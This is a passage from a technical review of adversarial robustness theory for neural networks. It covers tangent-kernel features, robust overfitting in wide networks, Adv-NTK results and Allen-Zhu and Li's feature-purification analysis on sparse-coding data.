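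The robust features were mostly those with the largest eigenvalues. Since training fits these features first, a wide network learns robust features early and adds the useful non-robust ones later. Accordingly, the network's loss gradients showed recognizable shapes early in training and looked like noise by the end.

The two-coordinate example from the definition of robust features shows how this order produces a trade-off. There, $x_1$ equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise, $x_2$ is always 0.01 times the label, and the attacker can shift each by 0.03. A linear model trained from zero has the inner product as its kernel. It ends up as $100x_2$, which splits into two features:

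| Classifier | Eigenvalue, divided by $n$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature, about $0.8x_1$ | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Second feature, about $100x_2-0.8x_1$ | 0.000036 | 100% | 0% |
| Their sum, $100x_2$ | | 100% | 0% |

The first feature is 99% fitted when $\eta nt$ reaches 4.6. The second takes about 28,000 times as long. When $\eta nt$ is about 9,100, the second feature is 28% fitted and accuracy under attack falls from 90% to zero. Clean accuracy stays at 90% until $\eta nt$ reaches about 16,300, when it rises to 100%, so the model loses all its robustness before it gains any accuracy.

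A general bound supports the same conclusion. In the kernel's function space, the squared norm of $f^{(i)}$ is $(v_i^\top Y)^2/\mu_i$, and the norm limits how fast the feature can change between similar inputs. If two features account for equal shares of the labels but one has an eigenvalue 100 times smaller, the limit for that feature is 10 times higher. Early stopping keeps the small-eigenvalue features from being fully fitted. In the regression theorem of Hou and colleagues, it filters the eigenvalues, with $1/t$ acting as a ridge penalty.

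A feature with a large eigenvalue can still be unreliable. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used the same decomposition on data with misleading patterns. In one training set, a small patch appeared in the corner of 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 but only 5% of those from 5 to 9. The features with the largest eigenvalues focused on the patch. For linear networks, Lim and colleagues proved that directions associated with larger clusters of training data get larger eigenvalues. A bright patch may well survive small pixel changes and so count as a robust feature, but it's useless on new images where patches appear equally often with both labels.

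### Keeping only the robust features

In the two-coordinate example, deleting the second feature leaves a classifier that is 90% accurate with or without an attack. Tsilivis and Kempe tried deleting features on images. They ranked the kernel features by their accuracy under attack, kept the most robust ones and summed them with their original weights. They measured the resulting classifier's accuracy on clean images, under FGSM and ten-step PGD attacks on that classifier, and under perturbations made for the full kernel.

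For classifying cars against aeroplanes, this gave some robustness, and an intermediate number of features gave the most. On MNIST, they kept up to about 30 features, but no set they tried both classified the ten digits well and stayed robust. They concluded that the robust features of ordinarily trained models are probably not enough for robust classification, and that something like adversarial training seems necessary, at least for the models they studied.

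This seriously weakens the simplest version of the fixed-feature account, in which a standard model contains a robust classifier and removing the model's fragile parts is enough to recover it. MNIST is one of the easiest image classification tasks, although a radius of 0.3 is large.

Part of the explanation is probably that robust features can sum to a classifier that isn't robust. Suppose the correct label is $+1$, one feature outputs $+1$, and an attack can lower it only to $+0.4$. A second feature outputs $-0.5$, which is wrong, and the attack doesn't change it. The first feature is robust at this input, but the sum falls from $+0.5$ to $-0.1$. With ten classes, the attacker needs to raise only one of the nine wrong answers above the right one. The plotted MNIST features also had individual accuracies of at most about 30%, so a good classifier needs many of them, and adding more means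 including less robust ones.

The eigenvectors may also cut the classifier in the wrong places. They separate directions that training fits at different speeds, and nothing in their definition refers to an attacker. In the table above, the non-robust feature $100x_2-0.8x_1$ contains the robust coordinate with the wrong sign. On images, a robust pattern could be spread over hundreds of eigenvectors, each of which also contains fragile patterns. (Dense mixtures, small components spread over many data directions inside a hidden weight, pose a similar problem in networks that learn features.)

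An earlier spectral method did account for the attacker when constructing its feature. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links every pair of data points within a chosen distance and takes the second eigenvector of the resulting graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links. Unlike the kernel features, this feature is provably robust, up to a change of sign, if the second and third eigenvalues are far apart and the second eigenvalue barely changes when the distance threshold rises by twice the perturbation radius.

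### Why other weights on fixed features could still work

Keeping or deleting features is a crude form of reweighting, since each feature gets either weight zero or the weight it had after training on clean data. Adversarial training of a lazy network can set the weights to any values. It also compares new inputs with perturbed training points, which the clean kernel features don't include.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, show what this adds. To first order, training against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker means penalizing the input gradient at every training point. For a kernel $K$ and two classes, the best function then has the form

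$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i)+\beta_i^\top\,\nabla_z K(x,z)\big|_{z=x_i}\Big].$$

The new second term describes how the comparison with $x_i$ changes when that training point moves slightly. In general, no reweighting of the clean kernel features can produce this term. With 10,000 images of 784 pixels, the number of coefficients rises from 10,000 to 7.85 million, though the kernel stays fixed. In the paper's experiments, an approximate version of this training made Gaussian-kernel classifiers more robust.

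Yadav and colleagues also found that some kernels resist attacks well after ordinary training. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel classifier trained with the logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy at radius 40/255, while two adversarially trained networks kept 28.0% and 20.1%. With the squared loss, which Tsilivis and Kempe used, the Gaussian kernel classifier kept only 12.5%, although its kernel width was tuned separately. The logistic classifiers had lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models. The failure on MNIST may therefore be due more to fitting tangent kernels with the squared loss than to fixed features in general.

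Learning features had mixed effects in those experiments. Yadav and colleagues tested recursive feature machines, which repeatedly adjust the kernel to emphasize the input directions the current fit is most sensitive to. On KMNIST, the fixed kernels were more robust, and more rounds of adjustment made the Laplacian version less robust. But on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the Gaussian version outperformed every other model and was 20 percentage points more accurate than the fixed kernel.

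Such high robustness figures for kernels need careful checking. In an earlier paper, *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) kept the tangent kernel fixed and altered the training images until kernel regression on them resisted PGD. On MNIST at radius 0.3, robust accuracy rose from 0.07% to 42.94%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But the robustness mostly disappeared under attacks that did not rely on the usual gradients. PGD had failed because the input gradients had become vanishingly small. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same defect in networks trained on the "robust" images of Ilyas and colleagues.

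Yadav and colleagues checked for this problem by adding a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. They found misleading gradients only in random-feature approximations of the Laplacian kernel. However, their white-box attacks all followed the cross-entropy loss, and estimated gradients help little where the output is truly flat. I would want to see the KMNIST result hold against attacks that use other losses before relying on it.

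### Adversarial examples outside the kernel features

Tsilivis and Kempe's evidence comes from simple tasks, because kernel derivatives take a lot of computation, and from one-step attacks on individual features. Their features are also specific to the training set, because each eigenvector assigns one number to each training point and has to be recomputed for new training data. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) proposes that such eigenvectors pick out meaningful features in trained networks, including transformers, but presents this as an empirical conjecture outside the theory. The second half of Tsilivis and Kempe's paper tracks how adversarial training changes a practical network's kernel.

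Some adversarial examples fool one network but not its retrained copies, and these may not use features of the data at all. Crawford and colleagues call them adversarial bugs. To find them, they trained four more copies of a network from different random seeds and averaged the copies' outputs. For each successful attack on the original network, they measured how much the perturbation changed this average, relative to the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the copies' outputs also resemble those for another class, while a value near 0 means that the attack exploits a quirk of the original network.

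For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1 depended strongly on the radius:

| Radius | Share below 0.1, ordinary training | Share below 0.1, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

At the usual radius of 8/255, the feature account covers almost every successful attack on the ordinary network. Bugs make up more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network, although far fewer attacks on it succeed. Crawford and colleagues caution that bugs and feature-based examples probably lie on a continuous scale, so the cutoff of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary.

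The two kinds behave differently. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label, while 85.7% of images built specifically not to fool the copies went back to the correct label. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that perturbs the weights instead of the inputs, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average perturbation needed to change the data features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

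Kernel features can't describe bugs of this kind. In the infinite-width limit with a zero initial function, every random seed gives the same classifier, so any attack that fools one copy fools them all. But in a finite lazy network with ordinary random initialization, each seed gives a different initial function with its own large gradient, and an attack that exploits that gradient would count as a bug by Crawford and colleagues' measure.

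## Long adversarial training in very wide networks

If adversarial training of a lazy network goes on long enough, its effect may disappear. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, derived a formula for adversarial training in the infinite-width limit. In that formula, the network first departs from the path of ordinary training and eventually arrives at the same solution. They propose this return as the main cause of robust overfitting. (The 2025 proof that Hou and colleagues contrast with the convergence theorems is the journal version of this paper.)

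### The attack as a multiplier on the error

A fixed perturbation radius complicates this kind of analysis because the attack stops abruptly at the boundary. Fu and Wang remove the boundary and let the attacker follow the loss gradient for a set time, with a strength $a_i(t)$ that can differ between training points and change during training.

For squared loss and a single output, write $r_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ for the error at a clean training point. The attack moves the input in the direction $r_i\nabla_x f$, so the error grows at a rate proportional to itself. If the input gradient stays constant along the way, with squared length $k_i$, the attack multiplies the error by

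$$g_i(t)=e^{k_i a_i(t)}\ge 1.$$

With $k_i=1$ and $a_i=1.1$, the attack raises an error of 0.2 to about 0.6 and moves the input by a distance of 0.4. When the clean error has fallen to 0.02, the same attack moves the input by 0.04. At zero error the input doesn't move, because the squared loss has no gradient there.

Training then acts on the enlarged errors. Let $G(t)$ be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, and absorb the learning rate into the time $t$. In the linearized network, the errors follow

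$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\Theta(X,X)\,G(t)\,r.$$

Ordinary training follows the same equation without $G$, so adversarial training in this model is ordinary kernel training with a separate learning rate for each clean example.

### The closed form and its assumptions

Solving this equation gives the counterpart of the formula for ordinary training. If the network starts at zero output,

$$f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\big)Y,\qquad \Xi(t)=\int_0^t G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

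The only change is that $\Xi(t)$ replaces the training time. Its diagonal entries are effective training times, one per example, and the attack affects the formula only through them. The formula is exact when the multipliers keep constant ratios to one another. When these ratios vary, Fu and Wang's proof combines exponentials of matrices that may not commute.

They prove that, over any fixed training time, the output of a fully connected network converges to that of the linearized model as the layers widen. The theorem requires an activation with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU, and assumes that the accumulated loss gradients stay bounded during both the attack and training.

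The number of input coordinates $d$ must also go to infinity. The theory scales inputs so their length grows like $\sqrt d$, and a perturbation of bounded length then becomes too small to change any kernel value. The formula therefore contains only clean training inputs, even though the network trains on perturbed ones.

### Why the effect fades

Suppose the kernel is the inner product and two training points of length 1 lie 60° apart, A with label $+1$ and B with label $-1$. The attack triples the error at A and leaves the error at B unchanged. Throughout ordinary training, the decision boundary would stay halfway between them, 30° from A.

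| Training time | Output at A | Output at B | Boundary, degrees from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 56 |
| 1 | 0.82 | −0.28 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.96 | −0.81 | 33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 30 |

Training fits A faster, which pushes the boundary away from A and towards B. Then training fits B as well, and the boundary returns to the middle. If the attack had tripled both errors, training would have followed the ordinary path at three times the speed, with no gain in robustness over ordinary training stopped earlier. Any benefit in this model must therefore come from differences between training points.

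Every update adds a weighted sum of kernel comparisons with the clean training points, and only one such sum fits all the labels exactly. Ordinary training ends at that sum, so adversarial training ends there too once the clean errors reach zero. In the formula, the entries of $\Xi(t)$ grow without limit, so the exponential vanishes and $\Xi$ drops out. On this account, early stopping helps because it ends training while $\Xi$ still affects the result.

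Fu and Wang make an exception for strong attacks, where some entries of $\Xi$ may outgrow the others so much that the argument breaks down. This exception seems unnecessary under their training equation. Since every multiplier is at least 1, $r^\top\Theta(X,X)^{-1}r$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\mu t}$, where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. If $\mu$ is positive, the errors therefore go to zero however strong the attack is.

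The return can hurt robustness only if the ordinary endpoint is fragile. Hou and colleagues proved that it is fragile when the labels are noisy, but only after very long training. With five input coordinates and a target as smooth as the kernel's own functions, their best stopping time grows like $n^{6/11}$, while their proof of fragility covers only times of order $n^{2.2}$ or longer. For 400 training points, these times are about 26 and 530,000, ignoring constants. The linear approximation holds only over a fixed time as the width grows, so a finite network might well leave the lazy regime before the proof applies.

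### What the infinite limit removes

Training adds a sum of kernel comparisons to the random starting function. As $d$ goes to infinity, the input gradient of this sum shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ if the coefficients are bounded, but the gradient of the starting function doesn't shrink. In the limit, the attacker can therefore exploit only the starting function, and $k_i$ is the squared gradient of that function. With the mirrored initialization that Gao and colleagues used, $k_i$ would be zero and adversarial training would coincide with ordinary training at every moment.

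Real kernels don't behave this way, as Tsilivis and Kempe showed by attacking the learned part alone. On real images, small eigenvalues make the coefficients large, so the learned part has a substantial gradient. The formula therefore describes a setting without the main kind of fragility that adversarial training has to remove.

### Training an infinitely wide network with Adv-NTK

If the robustness comes from the effective training times, one can tune them directly. Fu and Wang's algorithm, Adv-NTK, does this with the infinite-width kernel. It replaces the diagonal of $\Xi(t)$ with free parameters, one for each training image and output class, and starts them at zero. Each step runs PGD against the current classifier on a batch of held-out images, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared loss on the perturbed images. The PGD attack has a fixed radius, unlike the attack in the theory.

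The CIFAR-10 experiments used 12,000 randomly drawn training images. Adv-NTK built its kernel from 10,000 of them and tuned the 100,000 parameters on the other 2,000 in 50 steps. The finite networks were trained adversarially on all 12,000 for 20,000 steps without data augmentation, and the plain kernel fitted the same images exactly. The table gives robust accuracy on the full test set against ten-step PGD at radius 8/255, averaged over three runs.

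| Architecture | Finite network, end of adversarial training | Plain kernel | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.93% | 2.81% | 23.45% |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.05% | 4.74% | 21.90% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.00% | 10.04% | 20.21% |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.62% | 1.31% | 26.79% |
| Convolutional, 5 layers | 11.12% | 1.65% | 23.48% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.00% | 3.50% | 13.13% |
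| ResNet-18 | 15.11% | 4.07% | 21.46% |

Adv-NTK is far more robust than the plain kernel, so a fixed kernel can support much more robustness than its exact fit shows. The table overstates Adv-NTK's advantage over finite networks, because the deepest ones scored 10.00%, which is chance level, and so had failed to train. It also uses the final networks, after robust overfitting. Fu and Wang acknowledge that Adv-NTK doesn't beat the best network that appears during adversarial training, and they suspect that the nonlinearity of finite networks provides additional robustness.

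On SVHN, finite networks often won outright. At radius 4/255, the three-layer convolutional network reached 57.07% and Adv-NTK 22.83%.

The experiment also doesn't compare Adv-NTK with a kernel stopped at the best single time for all examples, which would test the theory more directly than Fu and Wang's comparison with a kernel trained to convergence. Early stopping alone makes kernels more robust, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from giving examples different training times.

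### Kernel regression on perturbed inputs

A different fixed-kernel account keeps the perturbed inputs in the fit. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, studied the function that minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y_i-f(x_i+\delta)\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2,$$

where $\|f\|$ is the norm in the kernel's function space and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the ridge penalty. They hold the training data fixed and let the radius $\varepsilon$ go to zero. To first order, each worst-case term is

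$$\big(|y_i-f(x_i)|+\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|\big)^2.$$

Once the function fits the labels, the remaining terms are $\varepsilon^2$ times the average squared gradient at the training points and $\lambda\|f\|^2$. If $\lambda$ is much larger than $\varepsilon^2$ (but still well below $\varepsilon$), the result is close to ordinary kernel regression. If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon^2$, the function fits the labels and becomes flat at every training point.

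Flatness there sounds desirable, but the function still has to get from one label to the next. Put training points at $t=-1$ and $t=1$ on a line, with labels $-1$ and $1$. When the two points are close together compared with the scale of the kernel, ordinary regression gives nearly the straight line $f(t)=t$. The flat solution is approximately

$$f(t)=\tfrac32 t-\tfrac12 t^3,$$

which has slope 0 at both training points and 1.5 halfway between them. An attacker with a small radius can do almost nothing at the training points, so the robust training loss is close to zero. A test input in the middle faces a slope 50% steeper than after ordinary regression.

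For general kernels and enough noiseless training points, Zhang and Li proved that too small a penalty makes the steepest slope at least 11% larger than after ordinary regression. In two special cases, a pair of nearby points and a quadratic kernel with orthogonal inputs, a penalty of order $\varepsilon^2$ gives both a smaller steepest slope and a lower test error than ordinary regression. They therefore propose a ridge penalty matched to the squared radius, or early stopping instead.

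One experiment tested early stopping on 50 synthetic training points in three dimensions, where the attacker picked the worst of 40 random perturbations. Test error fell from 0.238 after ten iterations to 0.136 after 1,000, then rose to 0.151 after 30,000. The steepest slope fell and rose in the same way.

The MNIST results supported the theory less well. Zhang and Li trained on randomly perturbed digits instead of attacked ones, which has a similar small-radius limit. For twos against sevens, the weakest penalty gave an error of 0.1615, close to the best value of 0.1603 and well below the 0.2149 of ordinary regression. Zhang and Li suspect numerical problems. The small-radius limit may also be a poor guide to training at a fixed radius, because it requires perturbations much smaller than the distances between training points.

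### Which account fits practical networks

Fu and Wang agree with Zhang and Li on early stopping but disagree with them about where long training leads. In Fu and Wang's limit, perturbed inputs have the same kernel values as clean ones, and the network ends at the same solution as in ordinary training. Zhang and Li keep the first-order effect of the perturbation, which introduces the kernel derivatives that Yadav and colleagues also found, and in Zhang and Li's analysis the network can end at a worse solution than in ordinary training.

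The robust training loss helps to distinguish between these explanations. If a practical network were returning to the ordinary solution, a fixed-radius attack would succeed on its training images again, and the robust training loss would rise. In robust overfitting, that loss keeps falling. Fu and Wang's training loss can fall only because their attack weakens as the clean errors shrink. I think this counts heavily against the return to ordinary training as the main cause in practice, while Zhang and Li's flat solution matches the observed pattern.

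A network that learns features can produce the same pattern. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) analyzes a two-layer convolutional network on structured data. It proves that adversarial training passes through three stages and ends in "robust memorization", where the network generalizes well on clean inputs but not under attack. According to Fu and Wang, an earlier version showed that the network gradually memorizes the random noise in individual training examples. They object that this version covers only shallow networks and doesn't explain why a network loses robustness it already had.

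A fixed kernel does not always overfit in this way. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* cites a 2023 proof that adversarially trained linear classifiers, whose features never change, can fit noisy data and still be nearly optimal under moderate attacks. Whether overfitting does harm therefore depends on the data and the attack radius as well as the training regime.

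The kernels of practical networks change during adversarial training, so the loss curves alone can't show why robust test accuracy falls. A more direct test would be to linearize the network at its peak robustness and continue adversarial training with the kernel frozen. If robust test accuracy fell as far as in the unfrozen network at the same robust training loss, changing the coefficients would be enough to explain the fall. The training losses need to match because a linearized network that hasn't fitted its data has had little chance to overfit.

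The reverse test would freeze the features of the overfitted network and retrain only their coefficients, with early stopping. If this restored the peak robustness, the features would still be good and the coefficients would have caused the drop in robustness. If no choice of stopping time or penalty restored it, the features would probably have deteriorated, which neither fixed-kernel account can explain.

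## Sparse-coding data, where adversarial training succeeds and the kernel fails

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, constructed an example in which learned features matter for robustness. On their data, ordinary training gives a two-layer network almost perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy. A short stage of adversarial training then makes the same network robust on new inputs while barely changing its weights. They also proved that on data of this kind, no reweighting of the network's tangent features at random initialization is robust. The separation is incomplete because the proofs cover different levels of sparsity.

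### Data made of a few active directions

Each input has $d$ coordinates and the form

$$x=Mz+\xi.$$

The columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and $\xi$ is noise. The entries of $z$ give how strongly each column is present, and most of them are zero. This is the sparse-coding model, which researchers have long used for images, text and speech.

The entries of $z$ are independent and symmetric around zero. Each is nonzero with a probability of order $k/d$, usually with a size of about $1/\sqrt k$, and reaches size 1 with a probability of order $1/d$. An input therefore has about $k$ active directions, and its noiseless part has a length of about 1. The label is

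$$y=\mathrm{sign}(w_\star^\top z),$$

where every entry of $w_\star$ has a size of order 1, so all directions matter about equally. The running example is $k=d^{0.36}$. With $d=10^6$, about 145 of the million directions are active in each input, typically with a strength of 0.083.

### Why ignoring weak signals helps

Without noise, the linear rule $f(x)=(Mw_\star)^\top x=w_\star^\top z$ classifies every input correctly, and its output is typically of order 1. An attacker can change that output by 1 with the perturbation

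$$\delta=-\frac{y\,Mw_\star}{\|w_\star\|^2},$$

whose length is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.001 in the example. It shifts each of the million directions by about a millionth, and the shifts add up to 1. No other linear rule does substantially better.

A rule that discards weak signals is much harder to fool:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^d w_{\star,j}\,(M_j^\top x)\;\mathbb 1\Big[|M_j^\top x|\ge\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt k}\Big].$$

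The threshold here is 0.042, so shifting a silent direction by a millionth has no effect. The attacker can still push the active directions, but there are only about $k$ of them, so a step of length $\tau$ changes their total contribution by at most about $\sqrt k\,\tau$. Changing the output by 1 therefore takes a step of about $1/\sqrt k=0.083$, which is 83 times as long as the step that defeats the linear rule. Allen-Zhu and Li show that, on almost all inputs, this rule withstands any perturbation much shorter than $1/\sqrt k$, and that no classifier can improve on the order of magnitude of this bound.

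The threshold also helps when there is no attacker. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a total length of about 1, or about 0.001 in each of the million directions. The linear rule adds up the noise from all of them, so its output contains as much noise as signal. The threshold rule adds up the noise from only the 145 active directions, which comes to about 0.012. Learning the individual directions therefore reduces the loss in ordinary training too.

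### How neurons find their directions

The network consists of $m$ symmetric pairs of ReLU units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-w_i^\top x-b)\Big].$$

Each pair acts as one neuron that outputs zero while $w_i^\top x$ lies between $-b$ and $b$ and grows linearly beyond that range. The full model also adds a little random noise to each neuron's input, which smooths the corners and simplifies the proofs. Gradient descent trains only the hidden weights $w_i$, using the logistic loss and a penalty on large weights. The output weights stay at 1, and the threshold $b$ rises on a preset schedule until it is just below $1/\sqrt k$.

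The hidden weights start as very small Gaussian vectors, and the threshold $b$ starts near the largest alignment that a typical neuron has with any direction. By chance, a few neurons start slightly more aligned than that with exactly one direction $M_j$. Such a neuron tends to fire when direction $j$ is strongly active, and since that direction also influences the label, the gradient step adds a multiple of $M_j$ to the neuron's weights. The contributions along other directions nearly cancel. As the threshold rises, only the neuron's alignment with $M_j$ grows fast enough to match it. Allen-Zhu and Li call this winning a lottery ticket and prove that every direction ends up with at least one winning neuron.

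The winning margin is tiny. At $d=10^6$, a sure winner's alignment is at least 5.28 standard deviations with its own direction and at most 5.27 with every other direction. With $d^{1.01}$ neurons, only about 6% of the directions would have a sure winner. Guaranteeing one for every direction therefore requires far more dimensions or a wider network, so the numbers for $d=10^6$ in this section only illustrate the scaling.

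Clean accuracy stays near 50% throughout this first stage. But by the end of the stage, the set of neurons that fire on each input is largely unrelated to the set at initialization, so the network has already left the lazy regime.

### Where the dense mixture comes from

Once the neurons have their directions, the loss starts to fall, and gradient descent adds something else to every neuron. The part of each update that points along $Mw_\star$ is approximately proportional to

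$$\mathbb E\Big[\ell'\;\mathbb 1[\text{neuron } i \text{ fires}]\;\,y\,w_\star^\top z\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[\ell'\;\mathbb 1[\text{neuron } i \text{ fires}]\;|w_\star^\top z|\Big],$$

where $\ell'$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for badly fitted inputs. The two sides are equal because $y$ is the sign of $w_\star^\top z$. Nothing on the right-hand side is negative, so ordinary training keeps pushing every neuron towards $Mw_\star$, the direction of the fragile linear rule.

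The penalty on large weights limits how far this goes. A neuron fires on a fraction of about $k/d$ of the inputs, so the push has order $k/d$. The penalty removes a fraction of order $1/d$ of the accumulated amount per unit of training time. The two balance when $w_i^\top Mw_\star$ is about $k$, which spread over $d$ directions makes $k/d$ for each. A typical winning neuron therefore ends up as

$$w_i\;\approx\;\Theta(1)\,M_j\;+\;\sum_{j'\ne j}\Theta\!\Big(\frac kd\Big)\,w_{\star,j'}\,M_{j'}.$$

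The sum is the dense mixture, which is small but contains every direction in the data. The next table gives its effects, assuming one neuron per direction and leaving out constants and slowly growing factors.

| Quantity | Order of magnitude | At $d=10^6$, $k=145$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture's component along each other direction | $k/d$ | 0.00014 |
| Length of the mixture, with a main part of length 1 | $k/\sqrt d$ | 0.14 |
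| Mixture's effect on the output for a clean input | $k^2/d$ | 0.02 |
| Mixture's effect under an attack of length $\tau$ | $\tau k^2/\sqrt d$ | $21\,\tau$ |
| Attack that flips the ordinarily trained network | $\sqrt d/k^2$ | 0.048 |
| Attack that flips a network without mixtures | $1/\sqrt k$ | 0.083 |

A clean input activates only 145 directions with mixed signs, so it hardly overlaps with the mixture. The resulting change of 0.02 has the correct sign, so ordinary training creates no pressure to remove it. But an attacker can move all million directions, each with the most damaging sign. The roughly 145 firing neurons then all contribute errors in the same direction.

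Theorem 5.1 assumes $k=d^{0.36}$, a width of $m=d^{1+c_0}$ with a small constant $c_0$, and polynomially many training examples. After about $d^{1.01}/\eta$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the hidden weights are nearly orthogonal to their starting values and the clean error is $o(1)$, meaning that it goes to zero as $d$ grows. The robust error is $1-o(1)$ at any Euclidean radius of at least $1/k^{0.5+10c}$, where $c$ is another small constant. All of this remains true for more than polynomially many further steps.

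Theorem 5.2 describes the weights behind this failure. Every neuron has at most a constant number of main directions, and at least order $d$ neurons have exactly one. The remaining components are at most $k/d^{1-c}$, and their average is within a factor of $d^c$ of $k/d$.

The theorem holds with unlimited, correctly labelled examples and with the penalty on large weights, so neither noisy labels nor a shortage of data causes this fragility, unlike in the kernel results on fitting noise. A robust network also minimizes the clean loss, but gradient descent doesn't converge to it. Even if each neuron started at its direction $M_j$, further ordinary training would add the mixture.

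The perturbation in the proof, $-\tau\,y\,Mw_\star/\|Mw_\star\|$, depends on the data and the label but not on the network. Two networks trained from different random seeds have different winning neurons, but both accumulate the same mixture, so the same perturbation makes both misclassify. This explains transfer without the infinite-width account's requirement that the networks compute the same function. The value $(Mw_\star)^\top x$ is also a useful non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, since a perturbation of order $1/\sqrt d$ can reverse its correlation with the label.

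### What adversarial training removes

The same calculation shows why training on attacked inputs reverses the process. Ignoring noise, the overlap of a clean input with $Mw_\star$, multiplied by the label, is $|w_\star^\top z|$, which is about 1. After the attack it becomes

$$|w_\star^\top z|-\tau\,\|w_\star\|.$$

At $\tau=0.05$ and $d=10^6$, the second term is about 50, so the gradient step now subtracts the mixture instead of adding it. The attack shifts the neuron's own direction $M_j$ by only about 0.00005, so the main part of the weight vector receives almost the same update as before.

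Adversarial training leaves each neuron's main direction in place and cleans up the rest of its weight vector, which Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification. Deleting whole neurons could not do this, because each neuron contains both a robust direction and a share of the mixture. In a toy model from *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), by contrast, adversarial training drops exactly the 70 features defined as non-robust in the data.

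Theorem 5.3 covers adversarial training that starts from the ordinarily trained network and runs for about $k^{2+c}/\eta$ further steps, with perturbations of Euclidean length at most $1/k^{0.5+c}$. The robust error is then $o(1)$ against the attack used in training, for any attack algorithm that meets a mild smoothness condition. If the algorithm is the fast gradient method, which takes a single step of the full allowed length along the gradient, the robust error is $o(1)$ against every perturbation of that length. The total squared change in the weights is an $o(1)$ fraction of their total squared length.

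The proof uses the same distance argument as Gao and colleagues, but the comparison network, at starting distance $D$, is now an ideal one that keeps only the main directions. Averaged over $T$ steps,

$$\text{robust loss}\;\le\;\text{clean loss before this stage}+\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}+o(1),\qquad D^2\approx\frac{k^2}{d}\,m,$$

up to slowly growing factors. The ordinarily trained network starts close to the ideal one because the mixtures are small. With $m$ only slightly above $d$, $D^2$ is about $k^2$, or 21,000 in the example, so $T$ needs to be only somewhat larger than $k^2/\eta$. The first stage needs about $d^{1.01}/\eta$ steps, which is 55 times as many before constants.

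The thresholds also explain why a one-step attack is enough for training. Each neuron's weight vector has length about 1, so a perturbation of length $\tau$ changes the neuron's input by at most about $\tau$. The theorem requires $\tau$ to be below the threshold $b$, so an attacker cannot activate a neuron whose direction is absent from the input. Since the same neurons stay active, the output is nearly linear in the perturbation, and for a linear function one gradient step gives the strongest attack. Unlike the convergence theorems for lazy networks, Theorem 5.3 covers attacks not used in training and bounds the robust test error.

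The proven gap between ordinary and adversarial training is narrow. Ordinary training fails at a radius of about $\sqrt d/k^2$, which is below $1/\sqrt k$ only if $k$ exceeds $d^{1/3}$. The theorem on adversarial training requires $k$ below about $d^{2/5}$. For $d=10^6$, this leaves values of $k$ from 100 to about 250. The two radii differ by a factor of at most $d^{0.1}$, which is about 4 at this dimension, and by a factor of only 1.7 at $k=d^{0.36}$. The theory shows a mechanism and a gap that grows with dimension, but does not predict the drop from high clean accuracy to zero robust accuracy that small perturbations cause on real images.

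### The kernel lower bound

A lazy version of this network keeps its random weights $w_i$ and trains only the coefficients of its tangent features. It computes

$$p(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m v_i^\top x\,\Big(\Pr[w_i^\top x+\rho_i\ge b_i]-\Pr[-w_i^\top x+\rho_i\ge b_i]\Big),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the smoothing noise and the vectors $v_i$ can be anything. Theorem 5.6 considers the easiest version of the data, without noise and with $M$ equal to the identity, so that a linear rule classifies clean inputs perfectly. For any fixed power $C>1$ and any width $m\le d^C$, there is a constant $c>0$ such that, with $k=d^c$ and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $1/k^{100}$, every such function has a robust error of at least

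$$\frac{1-o(1)}{2}.$$

(The main text prints $k=1/d^c$, which cannot be right for a number of active directions. The appendix sets the radius to $d^{-c_6}$ for a constant $c_6$ and lets $k$ range from $d^{c_6/100}$ to $d^{0.5-c_6/100}$, so the statement should read $k=d^c$.)

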